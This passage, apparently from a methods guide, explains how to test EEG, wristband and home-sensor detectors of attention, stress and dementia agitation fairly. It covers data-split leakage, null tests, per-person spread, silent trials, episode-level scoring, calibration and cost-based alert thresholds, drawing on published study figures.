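| ESAA (Mandarin) | 85.4–91.6% | 56.0–59.8% | 55.8–56.0% | 63.2% |
| Fuglsang'20 (Danish, ages 51–76) | 82.7–88.6% | 67.1–70.5% | 65.7–68.9% | 63.8% |

Alavi and Williamson warn against relying on the comparison in the first row, the most dramatic one, because they consider the task ill-posed under this split. In the KU Leuven experiment, the side a person attended to was tied to the story. When the test uses only unseen stories, the correct answer for any one listener is always "left" or always "right", so the score cannot show whether a program can tell the two apart.

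The Danish DTU and Mandarin ESAA recordings are better evidence, and the programs lost between 13 and 35 points on them. Using five seconds of data instead of one did not help DARNet, which went from 54.5% to 53.2% on the DTU recordings, while CoupleFlow rose from 61.4% to 76.2%. A program that follows attention should improve with more data. The Fuglsang'20 recordings are an exception, where the side programs stayed at around 70%. Alavi and Williamson suggest that these programs may be detecting either a real brain response to the direction of attention or just where people were looking.

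Their own earlier work had the same problem. It assigned half-overlapping five-second windows to training and test at random, and one decoder scored 86.4% on the KU Leuven data and 83.6% on DTU. With whole trials kept out of training, that decoder scored 55.9% and 56.2%. A second decoder fell from 76.1% to 57.5% on KU Leuven and from 74.4% to 57.7% on DTU.

Alavi and Williamson also tried the first decoder on the NJU dataset, in which the EEG does not line up with the audio at any time shift they tested. No decoder can follow speech in such data, yet this one scored 86.0% with the random split. They conclude that the accuracy could only have come from the split.

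They also measured how much of the inflation came from repeated stories. When they kept whole trials out of training but let the same stories appear in other trials, no decoder they tested gained more than 2 points. For these decoders, most of the inflation therefore came from testing on trials that were partly in the training data.

### Null tests

A null test removes the information a detector is supposed to use and checks that its accuracy falls to chance. Alavi and Williamson ran two kinds on CoupleFlow. In one, they swapped the brain recording for that of another trial by the same listener. In the other, they kept the right recording but shifted it by at least two seconds, so it no longer matched the speech. The shift leaves the electrode contact, posture and everything else about the trial unchanged, so a decoder that merely recognises the trial would still do well.

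Null tests can also reveal whether a decoder is relying on the sound instead of the EEG. In the MAESTRO dataset, people in a room attended to one of four talkers, and the attended talker was always the loudest. A decoder could get every answer right by picking the loudest voice without using the EEG, but it would then do equally well with somebody else's EEG. CoupleFlow scored 46.4% from five seconds of data and about 25% in the null tests, which is chance for four talkers.

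On the two-talker recordings, CoupleFlow's null results were between 49.7% and 50.5% for windows of up to ten seconds. For windows of 20 to 60 seconds, they ranged from 42.5% to 61.1% because there were few windows to test. A tester should therefore repeat the shuffle many times and look at the whole range, since a single null score of 55% may be due to chance. CoupleFlow's mathematics guarantees chance accuracy when the EEG carries no information about the speech, so null results near 50% mainly confirm that the program works as designed. A null test would be more informative for a detector without this guarantee.

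Correcting timing errors can also lower a score. The MAESTRO timestamps ran 0.78 seconds ahead of the sound, so each window included some EEG recorded before the speech it was supposed to reflect. When Alavi and Williamson corrected this, CoupleFlow's accuracy over whole trials fell from 78.3% to 71.2%. They treat the lower figure as their main result.

The same idea works for other sensors. To test the father's wristband, a tester could pair Monday's signals with Tuesday's labels, hour by hour. If he usually becomes agitated around five o'clock, a detector that has learned his daily rhythm will still beat chance on the mismatched days. The difference between its real score and this null score measures how much the wristband adds beyond knowing the time of day.

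### The spread across people

In a leave-one-person-out test, developers train a program on everybody except one person, test it on that person, and repeat for each person in turn. Shahriar (2025) did this in *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* with three public datasets from the Empatica E4, a research wristband that records pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement.

| Task | Possible answers | Leave-one-person-out mean | Best score with an 80/20 split |
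| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stress or one of two kinds of exercise | 3 | 71.5% | 96.2% |
| High or low exam mark | 2 | 63.2% | 97.7% |
| Rest or mental effort | 2 | 49.9% | 98.5% |

Shahriar describes the 80/20 split as also keeping each person's data out of either the training set or the test set. That is hard to reconcile with the gaps of 25 to 49 points between its scores and the leave-one-person-out scores, so the leave-one-person-out scores are the safer guide.

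The last task is the closest to detecting overload, and the wristband failed at it. Its mean score of 49.9% may be even worse than it looks, because the precision and recall that Shahriar reports for the 80/20 split imply that about 63% of the test windows had the same correct answer. If the proportion was similar in the leave-one-person-out test, a program that always gave that answer would have scored about 63%.

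The exam data came from ten students, each of whom had one fixed label, so a program could get the label right by recognising the student. Shahriar tested on each student in turn after training on the others. Accuracy averaged 63.2%, but it was above 85% for some students and below 40% for others.

For someone deciding whether to use a device, the spread in accuracy between users matters more than the mean. Suppose one detector is 75% accurate for everybody, and another is 95% accurate for half its users and 55% for the rest. They have the same mean, but the second is nearly useless to the latter group. If the maker can tell in advance which group a person is in, for instance by a short trial at home, the second detector may be the better product. If not, a buyer has an even chance of getting a device that hardly works for them.

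The spread also determines how far to trust the mean. Suppose ten people have a mean accuracy of 75% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the mean is 15 / √10, or 4.7 points, so the true mean could easily be 66% or 84%. A developer who treated the ten people's 5,000 windows as independent would calculate a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 5,000), or 0.6 points, which would make the result look much more precise than it is. With thousands of windows from ten people, a tester can learn a lot about how accurate the system is for those people but little about how accurate it will be for someone new.

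A tester should report sensitivity and false alarms for each person, and how many people's results met a minimum chosen in advance. The tester should also examine the worst results closely, because they may come from people with a particular tremor, medicine or type of dementia.

### When testing within one person is legitimate

Some systems learn from each user before they start to help. If the father's wristband will spend its first weeks learning his signals, the test should measure how well it works for him afterwards. A person-independent test would underestimate that. Razmara and colleagues recommend testing within people when personalisation is the aim, and Del Pup and colleagues accept this approach for brain-computer interfaces.

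Personal data can make a large difference. CoupleFlow lost between 3.4 and 9.2 points on most datasets when the listener was new. On one set of English recordings, it fell from 63.6% to 50.1%, so without data from the listener it was no better than guessing.

The test days must still be separate from the training days, and the maker should say how much labelled data each user has to provide. If the wristband needs 20 labelled episodes of agitation and the father has two a week, somebody has to record them for ten weeks before the wristband is ready. A tester should also look for personalisation that the maker does not mention. For example, Shahriar rescaled each person's signals using that person's own average and variability, which a new wristband would not have on its first morning.

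### Checklist for reading a paper's split

1. Find out what the researchers kept out of training: windows, trials, days, people or homes. If a paper says only "80/20" or "ten-fold cross-validation", assume that they mixed windows from the same people.
2. Compare this with the claim. A score from known people says little about new ones.
3. Check whether the windows overlap and, if so, whether the researchers divided the recordings before cutting them up.
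4. Check whether each person, or each session, has only one label. If so, recognising the person or session is enough to get the answer right.
5. Count how many versions of the system the researchers tried, and check that they chose between them without using the test data.
6. Look for preparation steps that used all the data. The procedure that Khan and colleagues list, for example, selects the most informative signals before it divides the people into groups.
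7. Work out what a program would score by always giving the most common answer.
8. Look for a null test, and for the range of its results.
9. Count the people, not the windows, and find the result for the person the system served worst.

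## Moving the test from the laboratory to the home

Even with a careful split of the data, a score is reliable only for the kind of place where the researchers recorded them. That place is often a laboratory or a hospital ward, but the kitchen device has to work in a home. Testers can move toward home testing in four stages, giving up some control at each stage for conditions closer to real use. The table applies these stages to the kitchen device.

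| Stage | What it can show | Result that should stop the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory: a counter, a kettle and planned mistakes | Whether the camera data differ between losing track and pausing to listen to the radio; whether the prompt comes within ten seconds | The device confuses the two even in good light, or the prompt comes late |
| Furnished test flat: people with dementia spend a day or more in ordinary rooms while observers watch | Whether detection survives evening light, unplanned tasks and a second person | Accuracy collapses when a visitor walks in or the light changes |
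| Silent running at home | How often the state occurs, how many prompts the speaker would have played, and how much data goes missing | Too many unneeded prompts a day, or too many confused spells that fall into gaps in the data |
| Live use at home | What the prompts do to the person and the household | Prompts distress her, make her abandon tasks or set off further prompts |

An early failure is more informative than an early success. A device that mistakes listening to the radio for confusion at a well-lit laboratory counter will not do better in a dim kitchen, while one that passes still needs the next test. The tester should set numbers for the last column before starting, because a team that has spent months installing cameras will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

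Some home recording can come before the laboratory work. After a few weeks of recording in two or three homes, researchers may find that the state hardly ever occurs, or that the only place for the camera faces a window.

### What changes at home

People move around more at home than in the laboratory, where volunteers mostly sit still. The stress score on a Garmin watch comes from heart rate variability, and *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* explains that the algorithm gives no score while it detects physical activity. This avoids scoring exercise as stress. But if the father paces when he is agitated, a watch like this would produce no readings during the episodes his daughter wants to know about.

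Sensors in a shared home also record the other people who live there. Bafaloukou, Schalkamp and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes*, used motion sensors, sleep mats and other household sensors to study 63 people with dementia, 49 of whom lived with carers. They compared each week's data with that household's own average, assuming that the carers' routines were stable. That assumption is reasonable for a carer who makes tea at eight every morning, but less so for one who gets up at night because her husband is agitated. Her movements then become part of the signal, and the detector may get worse when she goes away for a week.

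A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, at a time the researcher chooses. A home system runs before and after every dose and through every change of prescription, so the tester needs a dated list of both. Without it, the tester may conclude that the person had a calmer month when a new tablet had slowed their pulse.

Sleep can also indicate agitation, but it is hard to record. Bafaloukou and colleagues found that a low breathing rate at night and greater alertness during sleep were among the most useful signs of an agitated week. *Benchmarking Early Agitation Prediction in Community-Dwelling People with Dementia* (Abedi, Chu and Khan, 2025) analysed TIHM, a public dataset from the homes of 56 people with dementia. It left sleep out because sleep data were missing for 70% of days, compared with 3% for motion data and 23% for measurements such as blood pressure.

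Gaps in the data do the most damage when the state being measured causes them. Farina and colleagues describe a study in which people were more likely to take off their wearable when they were most agitated. Bafaloukou and colleagues treat the gaps in their data as unrelated to agitation because those gaps came mainly from sensor outages and server failures. That assumption is reasonable for a wall-mounted sensor, but not for a wristband, which an agitated person can take off.

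The hardest change is that participants at home don't produce the state on cue. The TIHM data cover 2,803 days, or about 11,200 six-hour blocks, and clinicians confirmed agitation in only 135 of those blocks (1.2%). Of the 56 participants, 29 had no episodes.

Abedi and colleagues tried to predict from one block whether agitation would occur in the next. Their best program had an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was 0.43. That is far better than guessing, which would score about 0.012, but it still implies a lot of false alarms.

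The program had partly learned what time of day episodes tend to occur. In the TIHM homes, 59% of episodes occurred between noon and 6 p.m., 33% between 6 p.m. and midnight, 8% between 6 a.m. and noon, and none between midnight and 6 a.m. A rule that ranked these six-hour blocks by time of day, without sensor data, would have an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75. The best program also used each person's history of agitation, which someone in a real home would have to keep recording.

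### Agitation detectors on the ward and at home

Farina and colleagues' review suggests that little of this work has taken place in people's own homes. Of its 19 reports, seven came from hospitals and five from care homes, where staff can charge a wristband and restart a router. The evidence is thinner than it might appear from 19 reports, because the median sample was ten people and just two projects produced ten of the reports. Only four reports linked detection to any kind of help.

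These proportions describe how well the equipment worked in use, not the whole field, because the reviewers excluded laboratory studies and re-analyses of existing data. Missing data ranged from 2% to the 52% mentioned earlier, and wearables in another study collected between 60% and 90% of the data the researchers expected.

Farina and colleagues note that the researchers whose system detected only 54% of reported events did not discuss why. A weak detector could produce that figure, but so could a good detector that records only part of the time. For example, a detector that catches 80% of episodes while recording, and records two thirds of the time, catches about 53% of all episodes (0.80 × 2/3). Testers should therefore report two sensitivities, one for the episodes that the sensors recorded and one for every episode that occurred. Engineers need the first to improve the algorithm, and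 a daughter who relies on the system's messages needs the second to know how often it will miss an episode.

In *Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings*, Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues (2025) reported much better results from a hospital pilot, with accuracy of up to 99% from a research wristband. They studied ten patients with moderate to severe dementia at a psychiatric hospital in Ontario. A nurse noted each episode of agitation, and the team used video from the common areas to find exactly when it started and ended. This gave them a better reference standard than is possible in most home studies.

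The problem is how Badawi and colleagues divided the data. Each patient had 20 to 32 minutes labelled as agitated and 560 to 581 labelled as normal. They built a separate program for each patient, training it on a random 70% of that patient's data and testing it on the other 30%. One woman had an episode that lasted 23 minutes. A random split would put about 16 of those minutes into training and the other 7, scattered among them, into the test. The program would then only have to recognise an episode that was already mostly in its training data.

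As a baseline for the accuracy figure, a program that always answered "calm" would be right for 95% to 97% of these minutes. Four of the ten patients' programs scored only 90% to 92%. The comparison may be unfair, though, because the test data probably did not keep the natural mix of calm and agitated minutes. Badawi and colleagues used up-sampling, which adds copies or imitations of the rarer kind of example. For one patient they report a sensitivity of 99.76%. In a single test, a figure that precise requires at least 400 agitated examples, but 30% of that patient's agitated minutes would be ten at most. Either the added examples ended up in the test, or the team cut the data into many overlapping windows. Either way, the training data could easily have included near-copies of the test data.

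They also report that the system could predict episodes at least six minutes ahead. They got this figure by looking back from known episodes and marking by hand where the signals began to change. They did not count how often the signals changed in the same way with no episode afterwards, so nobody can know how many of the early warnings would be false.

The 99% is evidence that a program trained on part of a patient's hospital stay can label other minutes from the same stay. It doesn't show that the wristband would detect that patient's next episode, let alone a new patient's. Badawi and colleagues leave testing at home to future work.

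Bafaloukou and colleagues' results were less encouraging. Their program detected weeks with agitation at 71% sensitivity and 75% specificity, using 512 weeks that researchers had labelled after contacting participants or their carers. The gap can't be attributed to the move into the home, because the earlier program classified minutes and this one classified whole weeks. A weekly result may help a clinician review someone's care, but it comes too late to help calm the person down.

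Malioukis, Snead and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia*. They reviewed 13 studies and concluded that wearables enable reliable detection of agitation, although they also describe the research as at an early stage. "Reliable" seems too strong for equipment that may record only half the time.

### Stress readings and people's own reports

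Many stress detectors have hardly been tested outside the laboratory. Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in college students. Of these, 84 used existing datasets, and about 67, or half of all the studies reviewed, used WESAD, a laboratory dataset of 12 men and 3 women. A shared dataset makes algorithms easier to compare, but after dozens of teams have tuned their algorithms on the same 15 people, a high score may mainly reflect how well the algorithms fit those people.

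In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) tested a smartwatch's stress score in daily life. Students at Dutch institutions wore a Garmin watch for 85 days, and four times a day their phones asked them to rate the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The stress analysis included 730 students. The researchers averaged the watch's score, which runs from 0 to 100, over the half hour around each answer.

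The students' stress ratings were almost unrelated to their watches' stress scores. When a student's rating rose by one point, the watch's score rose by an average of 0.49 points, so the full range from "not at all" to "very much" stressed corresponds to about 3 points out of 100. The score was about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning, however stressed the student felt. The standardized association between ratings and scores was 0.026, where 1 would be a perfect match. For many students it was negative, meaning their watches tended to show slightly less stress when they felt more. Siepe and colleagues tried 15 ways of matching the readings to the answers and got similar results each time.

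Missing data were a problem here too, even with young volunteers. For the typical student, 42% of the stress readings and 33% of the self-reports were missing.

The same watches did better on other measures. When students rated their sleep one point better than usual, the watches had recorded about 20 more minutes of sleep, a standardized association of 0.26. The association for tiredness fell between those for sleep and stress, at 0.08 in the expected direction. Careless answers or badly worn watches alone are therefore unlikely to explain the failure on stress.

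The watch's stress readings and its wearers' self-reports may measure different things, a possibility that Siepe and colleagues take seriously and call a "semantic gap". Heart rate reflects arousal, which also rises with pleasant excitement, as Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, points out in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025). The team also cites a study in which the watch's stress readings rose after a vaccination even in people who reported no side effects, so the watch may have detected a real change that its wearers hadn't noticed. In Siepe and colleagues' own study, the self-report was a single question, and most students gave low ratings most of the time, which leaves little variation for any sensor to match.

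The reply is a good one, and it means that a weak association doesn't show which measure is wrong. But if the watch measures arousal, its maker should call the reading arousal, and a system that uses the reading to decide when to offer help needs separate evidence that aroused people want or need it. For example, a tablet that simplifies its instructions whenever its user is excited about a grandchild's visit is a nuisance even if it measures arousal correctly.

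The reply is strongest for people who cannot report how they feel. A man with severe dementia may have a racing pulse because of pain that he can't describe, and no questionnaire would reveal it. The tester still has to compare the signal with something, such as a trained observer's record or a known event. *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors* describes a study that followed students through an exam week and an ordinary week, then tested whether mood ratings, body signals or both together could identify the week. This design could be adapted for people who cannot report how they feel, because the exam timetable gives a reference that doesn't depend on either measure.

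None of these students had dementia, and the association could be stronger or weaker in people who have it. A maker who wants to use a stress reading in dementia care will have to measure the association in that group.

### Silent running

*Silent running* means operating the system in a real home and recording its inferences, but switching off its responses so that its mistakes don't affect the person. Hospitals call this a silent trial or shadow mode.

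*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from a children's hospital that shows why this stage is useful. The team had built a program that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its area under the ROC curve was 0.90. When they ran it silently on new patients for about five months, the figure fell to 0.50, the same as guessing. At the chosen threshold, the program flagged every kidney, so doctors would have received a warning about every infant if the hospital had gone straight to live use.

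The team first suspected a change in the patient population, because the new patients were younger and more of them had the problem on the right side. Adjusting for these differences raised the figure only to 0.51. The main fault was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the figure to 0.85. The team then retrained the program and ran it silently on a further 202 patients, where it scored 0.91.

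The team needed that further run because it had used the first silent data to repair the program. A maker who adjusts the kitchen device after a month of silent running therefore needs another month, preferably in other homes.

Silent trials have no formal guidelines, and practice varies widely, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* requires teams to document, before going live, how the system handles deliberately difficult inputs. To test the kitchen device this way, the tester could let steam cloud the lens, unplug the router, or ask a visitor to make the coffee.

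Running a system silently is harder in a home than in a hospital. Kwong and colleagues could look up later which infants had had surgery, but no medical record shows whether a woman lost track of her coffee at ten past eight, so somebody has to label video or keep a diary. The household must also understand that the speaker will stay quiet even if she leaves a pan on the hob. The team should decide beforehand who reviews the recordings, how soon, and what that person does if they see something dangerous.

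### How many days at home

Suppose the father has an episode of agitation every four days, a third of the data go missing, and the tester wants to record 30 episodes. The expected number of recorded episodes per day is 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6, so the test needs

30 ÷ 1/6 = 180 days.

With no missing data, the test would need 120 days. With missing data, 180 days gives an average of 30 recorded episodes, so the tester has only about an even chance of getting that many. A 90% chance requires about 223 days if episodes occur independently of one another, and longer if they cluster. If the wearer tends to take the wristband off when agitated, so that half of the episodes go unrecorded, it would take 240 days just to average 30.

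Six people with the same rate of episodes could supply the 180 days in one month. That would be quicker and suit a claim about new users, but each person would contribute only about five episodes, too few to tell whether the system works for that person. The tester would also have to choose people known to have frequent episodes. In the TIHM homes, episodes averaged one every 21 days. At that rate, with a third of the data missing, capturing 30 episodes would take about 930 days of recording.

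Thirty episodes is a modest target. If the wristband detects 24 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%.

### Switching the responses on

The BESI project moved into live use in steps. *Dementia Caregiver Experiences and Recommendations* describes trials of 30 or 60 days in the homes of people with dementia and their caregivers. The 60-day trials included live notifications and suggestions for what to do. Farina and colleagues report that one caregiver found the notifications irritating after a while because they came too late. Running the system without sending notifications could have measured the delay, but it could not have shown that the late notifications would irritate the caregiver.

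Live use also lets designers ask people about their own state. Bogeman, Zerban and colleagues (2026) tested the feasibility of a phone-based system that combines self-reports with body signals in real time and offers help at moments of high stress. Combining the two is a sensible response to the weak association between them, at least for people who can answer questions on a phone.

When the kitchen speaker starts giving prompts, the tester should keep recording exactly as in the silent period and compare the two periods. If the device detected four confused spells a day while silent and detects nine now that it speaks, the prompts themselves may be making her stop and look round.

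## Counting errors per day and deciding when to act

A false alarm rate of 1% can mean one needless interruption a month or hundreds a day, depending on how often the system makes a decision. Suppose a headband like PV-Care's starts a new four-second window every two seconds. It would make 28,800 decisions in 16 waking hours. Liu and Gowda included the Resting state partly so that the system would not disturb people who don't need help. But if the network mistook just 1% of windows for Learning or Memory Recall on a day when the wearer needed no help, it would produce 288 false triggers, or one every three minutes and twenty seconds. Reducing this to one a day through accuracy alone would require a specificity of about 99.997%.

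The kitchen device has fewer chances to make errors because it only needs to run while someone is making a drink. In 20 minutes of use a day, it makes 600 decisions. With a specificity of 90%, it would still give 60 false alarms a day if every positive window set off a prompt.

The table shows the effect of rarity on the same 28,800 decisions, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| Share of windows with the state | Correct detections a day | False detections a day | Positive predictive value |
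| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12,960 | 720 | 95% |
| 10% | 2,592 | 1,296 | 67% |
| 1% | 259 | 1,426 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 26 | 1,439 | 2% |

One percent of 16 waking hours is nearly ten minutes, so many of the states that matter will be rarer than that.

### Combining windows before acting

Designers usually require several positive windows before the system acts. Much of the experience with such rules comes from seizure detection. A seizure, like an hour of agitation, is a rare episode that a device has to pick out from days of ordinary signals, though it is not a cognitive state in the sense used here. *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (2025) counts a detection only when at least 8 of 10 consecutive segments are positive. The wearable in *An ESP32-S3 Multimodal Wearable Sensor Platform with Embedded XGBoost* requires a probability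 of at least 0.85, smooths its output over two windows, waits for three windows to confirm, and leaves at least 60 seconds between alarms. Its reported false alarm rate was 0.31 per 24 hours, or about one every three days. Such rules slow the response and cause more misses when a seizure is short or unusual.

In practice, errors in neighbouring windows cluster, because the windows share data and whatever caused the error usually lasts. This limits how many of the headband's 288 false triggers a day can be removed by requiring three positives in a row. If errors were independent, the rule would leave 28,800 × 0.01³ false triggers a day, or about one every five weeks. But if each bout of chewing causes false positives in ten windows in a row, the 288 false windows come from about 29 bouts, and each bout still triggers the system, so the wearer would get about 29 false alarms a day. A tester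 therefore has to measure the benefit of smoothing on recordings of ordinary days.

### Scoring by episode

The father's daughter wants to know how many of his agitated spells the wristband caught and how often it messaged her for nothing. She can't get either number from window scores. Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024), in *SzCORE*, proposed standard rules for counting seizures as whole events. *EEGAgentBench* (2026) sets out rules of this kind step by step:

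1. Merge events less than 90 seconds apart, separately in the expert's record and in the detector's output.
2. Split any event longer than five minutes into shorter ones.
3. Widen each event in the expert's record by 30 seconds before and 60 seconds after, because experts find it hard to mark exactly when a seizure starts and ends.
4. Count a widened event as detected if any detection overlaps it, however briefly, and as missed otherwise.
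5. Count each detection that overlaps none of the widened events as a false alarm.

There is no natural way to count the seizures that didn't happen, so this method has no true negatives and no specificity. Dan, Pale and colleagues use false alarms per day instead.

Copying the seizure settings would distort a test of agitation. The five-minute limit would split a 40-minute spell into eight events, so a wristband that sent one message at the start would appear to miss most of them. Testers have to choose settings that suit the state, and do it before they see the results.

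Suppose the father is agitated from 5:00 to 5:40 and again from 7:00 to 7:10. The wristband detects agitation at 4:20–4:22, 5:12–5:14, 5:16–5:20 and 5:35–5:37, and messages his daughter each time. The tester merges detections less than five minutes apart and allows no tolerance at either end.

| Way of counting | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Agitated minutes detected, before merging | 8 of 50 (16%) |
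| Episodes detected | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Episodes detected within ten minutes of starting | 0 of 2 |
| False alarms | 1 |
| Messages the daughter receives | 4 |

The tester merges the detections at 5:12 and 5:16, but the daughter's phone still buzzes twice. If the scoring merges detections, the device should merge its messages in the same way. The detection at 5:35 doesn't count as a false alarm because it falls in an episode that the wristband already caught. *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events* (2017) criticizes any-overlap scoring for this reason, and because it tends to produce much higher sensitivities than stricter methods.

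A late detection also counts as a success unless the tester sets a limit. *RobustSeiz* (2026) therefore reports the delay between the start of each seizure and its first detection. Doctors treat a convulsive seizure that lasts five minutes as an emergency, so an alarm can come too late to be useful and still raise the score. The written claim for the kitchen device allows ten seconds, so its tester should count any later prompt as a miss.

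Other timing errors matter when the response lasts as long as the state does. *A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) distinguishes fragmentation (one event detected as several), merging (several detected as one), underfill (a detection that covers only part of the event) and overfill (one that runs past its end). If a tablet simplifies its screen while its user is overloaded, overfill would keep the screen simple for too long. A tester could also measure the share of the total time for which the system's label is right, as *TRACE* (2026) does for activity recognition in smart homes.

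Even with lenient rules, detecting episodes in new people is hard. In *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025) ran 28 algorithms on 4,360 hours of EEG from 65 patients whose recordings the developers had never seen. The algorithm with the best combined score detected 37% of seizures and gave 1.34 false alarms a day, and 29% of its detections were correct. Among the top five, sensitivity ranged from 30% to 58% and false alarms from 1.34 to 14 a day. These algorithms had data from 19 electrodes, and three specialists had agreed on every seizure, but a detector of momentary confusion will rarely have either advantage.

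The number of false alarms per day also depends on who wears the device. *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* reported 0.83 a day, compared with 0.2 in an earlier study with the same sensors. The researchers suggest that longer recordings and a larger share of active children may explain the difference. Similarly, an agitation detector tested on people who sit most of the day is likely to give more false alarms when worn by someone who gardens.

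### Agitation alarms in a real home

Abedi and colleagues report areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves of 0.97 and 0.43 for their best program on the TIHM data, but in that test the same person's data could appear in both the training and test sets. They also tested simpler versions, without the time of day or current agitation as inputs, on people who were not in the training data. The table converts the sensitivities and specificities they report into numbers of alarms over about 10,800 six-hour blocks (2,700 days), 135 of them with agitation.

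| Program | Agitated blocks predicted | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right | Average time between false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LightGBM | 7 | 30 | 19% | 90 days |
| Gradient boosting | 106 | 920 | 10% | 3 days |
| Logistic regression | 113 | 1,330 | 8% | 2 days |
| Naive Bayes | 122 | 2,680 | 4% | 1 day |

All four had similar areas under the ROC curve, from 0.86 to 0.89, but the first would rarely alert a family, while the last would bother them every day. Abedi and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare agitated blocks when they trained these versions. Without that weighting, gradient boosting never predicted agitation and was still right in 98.75% of blocks, which no other program beat.

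Gradient boosting gave false alarms in 9% of calm blocks, but it decided only four times a day, so this meant an average of one false alarm every three days. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the alarm triggers. A phone call is a minor interruption, but cancelling someone's afternoon out every three days would be a serious loss. The average also obscures a difference between homes, since more than half of the participants had no recorded agitation and every alarm in their homes was false.

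Bafaloukou and colleagues built a weekly screening tool with a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 75%, so it would give a false alarm in about one calm week out of four. They report that 72% of its positive results were right, but agitation occurred in 242 of the 512 labelled weeks (47%). If agitation occurred in only 10% of weeks, about 24% of positive results would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity.

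### Calibration

A designer needs calibrated probabilities to choose a sensible action threshold. If a detector is calibrated, the state is present in, for example, 20% of the windows to which it gives a probability of 20%. A good area under the ROC curve doesn't guarantee calibration, because it depends only on how the detector ranks the windows.

*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) compared programs that decide at each pause in a conversation whether someone needs a short hint, such as a name they are reaching for. The threshold that worked best on the validation data was 0.13 for one program and 0.70 for another, although both did the same task on the same conversations. A designer who swapped one program for the other and kept the old threshold would get a very different number of hints.

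To check calibration, a tester sorts the windows into groups by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with how often the state was present. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. For attention decoding with two talkers, Alavi and Williamson found errors between 0.08 and 0.17 and overconfident predictions. They reduced the errors to 0.028 or less by rescaling the scores with a single number for each dataset, fitted on validation data.

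Such a correction multiplies the log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by a constant. For example, a prediction of 95% has odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94. Halving the log-odds to 1.47 lowers the prediction to 81%.

Calibration can fail again when the device moves into a home, because the state is usually rarer there. Suppose a designer trained the kitchen device on recordings in which the woman had lost track half the time. The device now gives a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If she loses track in only 5% of windows at home, the corrected odds are 4 × 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.21, which is a probability of 17%. This correction assumes that confusion looks the same at home as in the recordings. Giving rare cases extra weight during training, as Abedi and colleagues did, inflates probabilities in a similar way.

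### Deriving the action threshold

Let *p* be the calibrated probability that the state is present, C_false the cost of acting when it is absent, and C_miss the cost of staying silent when it is present. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and silence has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

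Each C value measures how much worse an error is than the right decision in the same situation. C_miss therefore compares silence with a prompt when the woman has lost track, and excludes any harm the prompt wouldn't have prevented. If prompts work only half the time, C_miss is half what it would be if they always worked.

For a word hint in conversation, a needless hint might cause 1 unit of harm and a missing one 2 units. The threshold probability of need for giving the hint is 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%. For a hob left on, a needless reminder might cause 1 unit of harm and a missing one 50, which lowers the threshold to 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%. A reminder given at that threshold is needless about 49 times out of 50, but it is still worth giving under these assumptions.

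The formula treats the costs as fixed, but they change if people start ignoring reminders. If false reminders lead the woman to ignore half of all reminders, C_miss for the hob falls to 25 and the threshold rises to about 4%. Each false reminder also makes the next correct one less useful, so its true cost is higher than the immediate annoyance.

The threshold also depends on the quality of the help. The error rates that Talukder and Haque report imply that about three quarters of the hints from their two-model system came at a pause that needed one, but only 24% were also exactly the expected words. That figure counts close synonyms as wrong, so it understates how useful the hints were. Suppose that only half of well-timed hints have the right word. Each hint saves 2 units when it is right and loses 1 unit when it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.5. The threshold then rises from 33% to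 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%.

*MemoProAgent* (2026) applies a similar idea to an assistant that remembers a person's past. The assistant speaks only if a memory is important enough to justify an interruption, not whenever one is relevant. The paper's benchmark gives credit for a correct prompt only if the assistant is otherwise silent. Adding an organized memory and the interruption rule raised a freely available model's score on this measure from below 10% to 37.5%.

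Many developers instead pick the threshold that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity. If the probabilities are calibrated, the system then acts whenever the state is more likely than usual. For a state present in 1% of windows, the threshold is 1%, which in effect treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be reasonable for a system that monitors a hob, but the frequent false alarms would make word hints unbearable.

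### Whose costs count

The people affected by an error often don't set the threshold. The woman hears every needless reminder, her daughter worries about the pan, and the neighbours share the risk of a fire. The maker may fear a lawsuit over one missed fire more than complaints about a thousand reminders, and so set the threshold too low.

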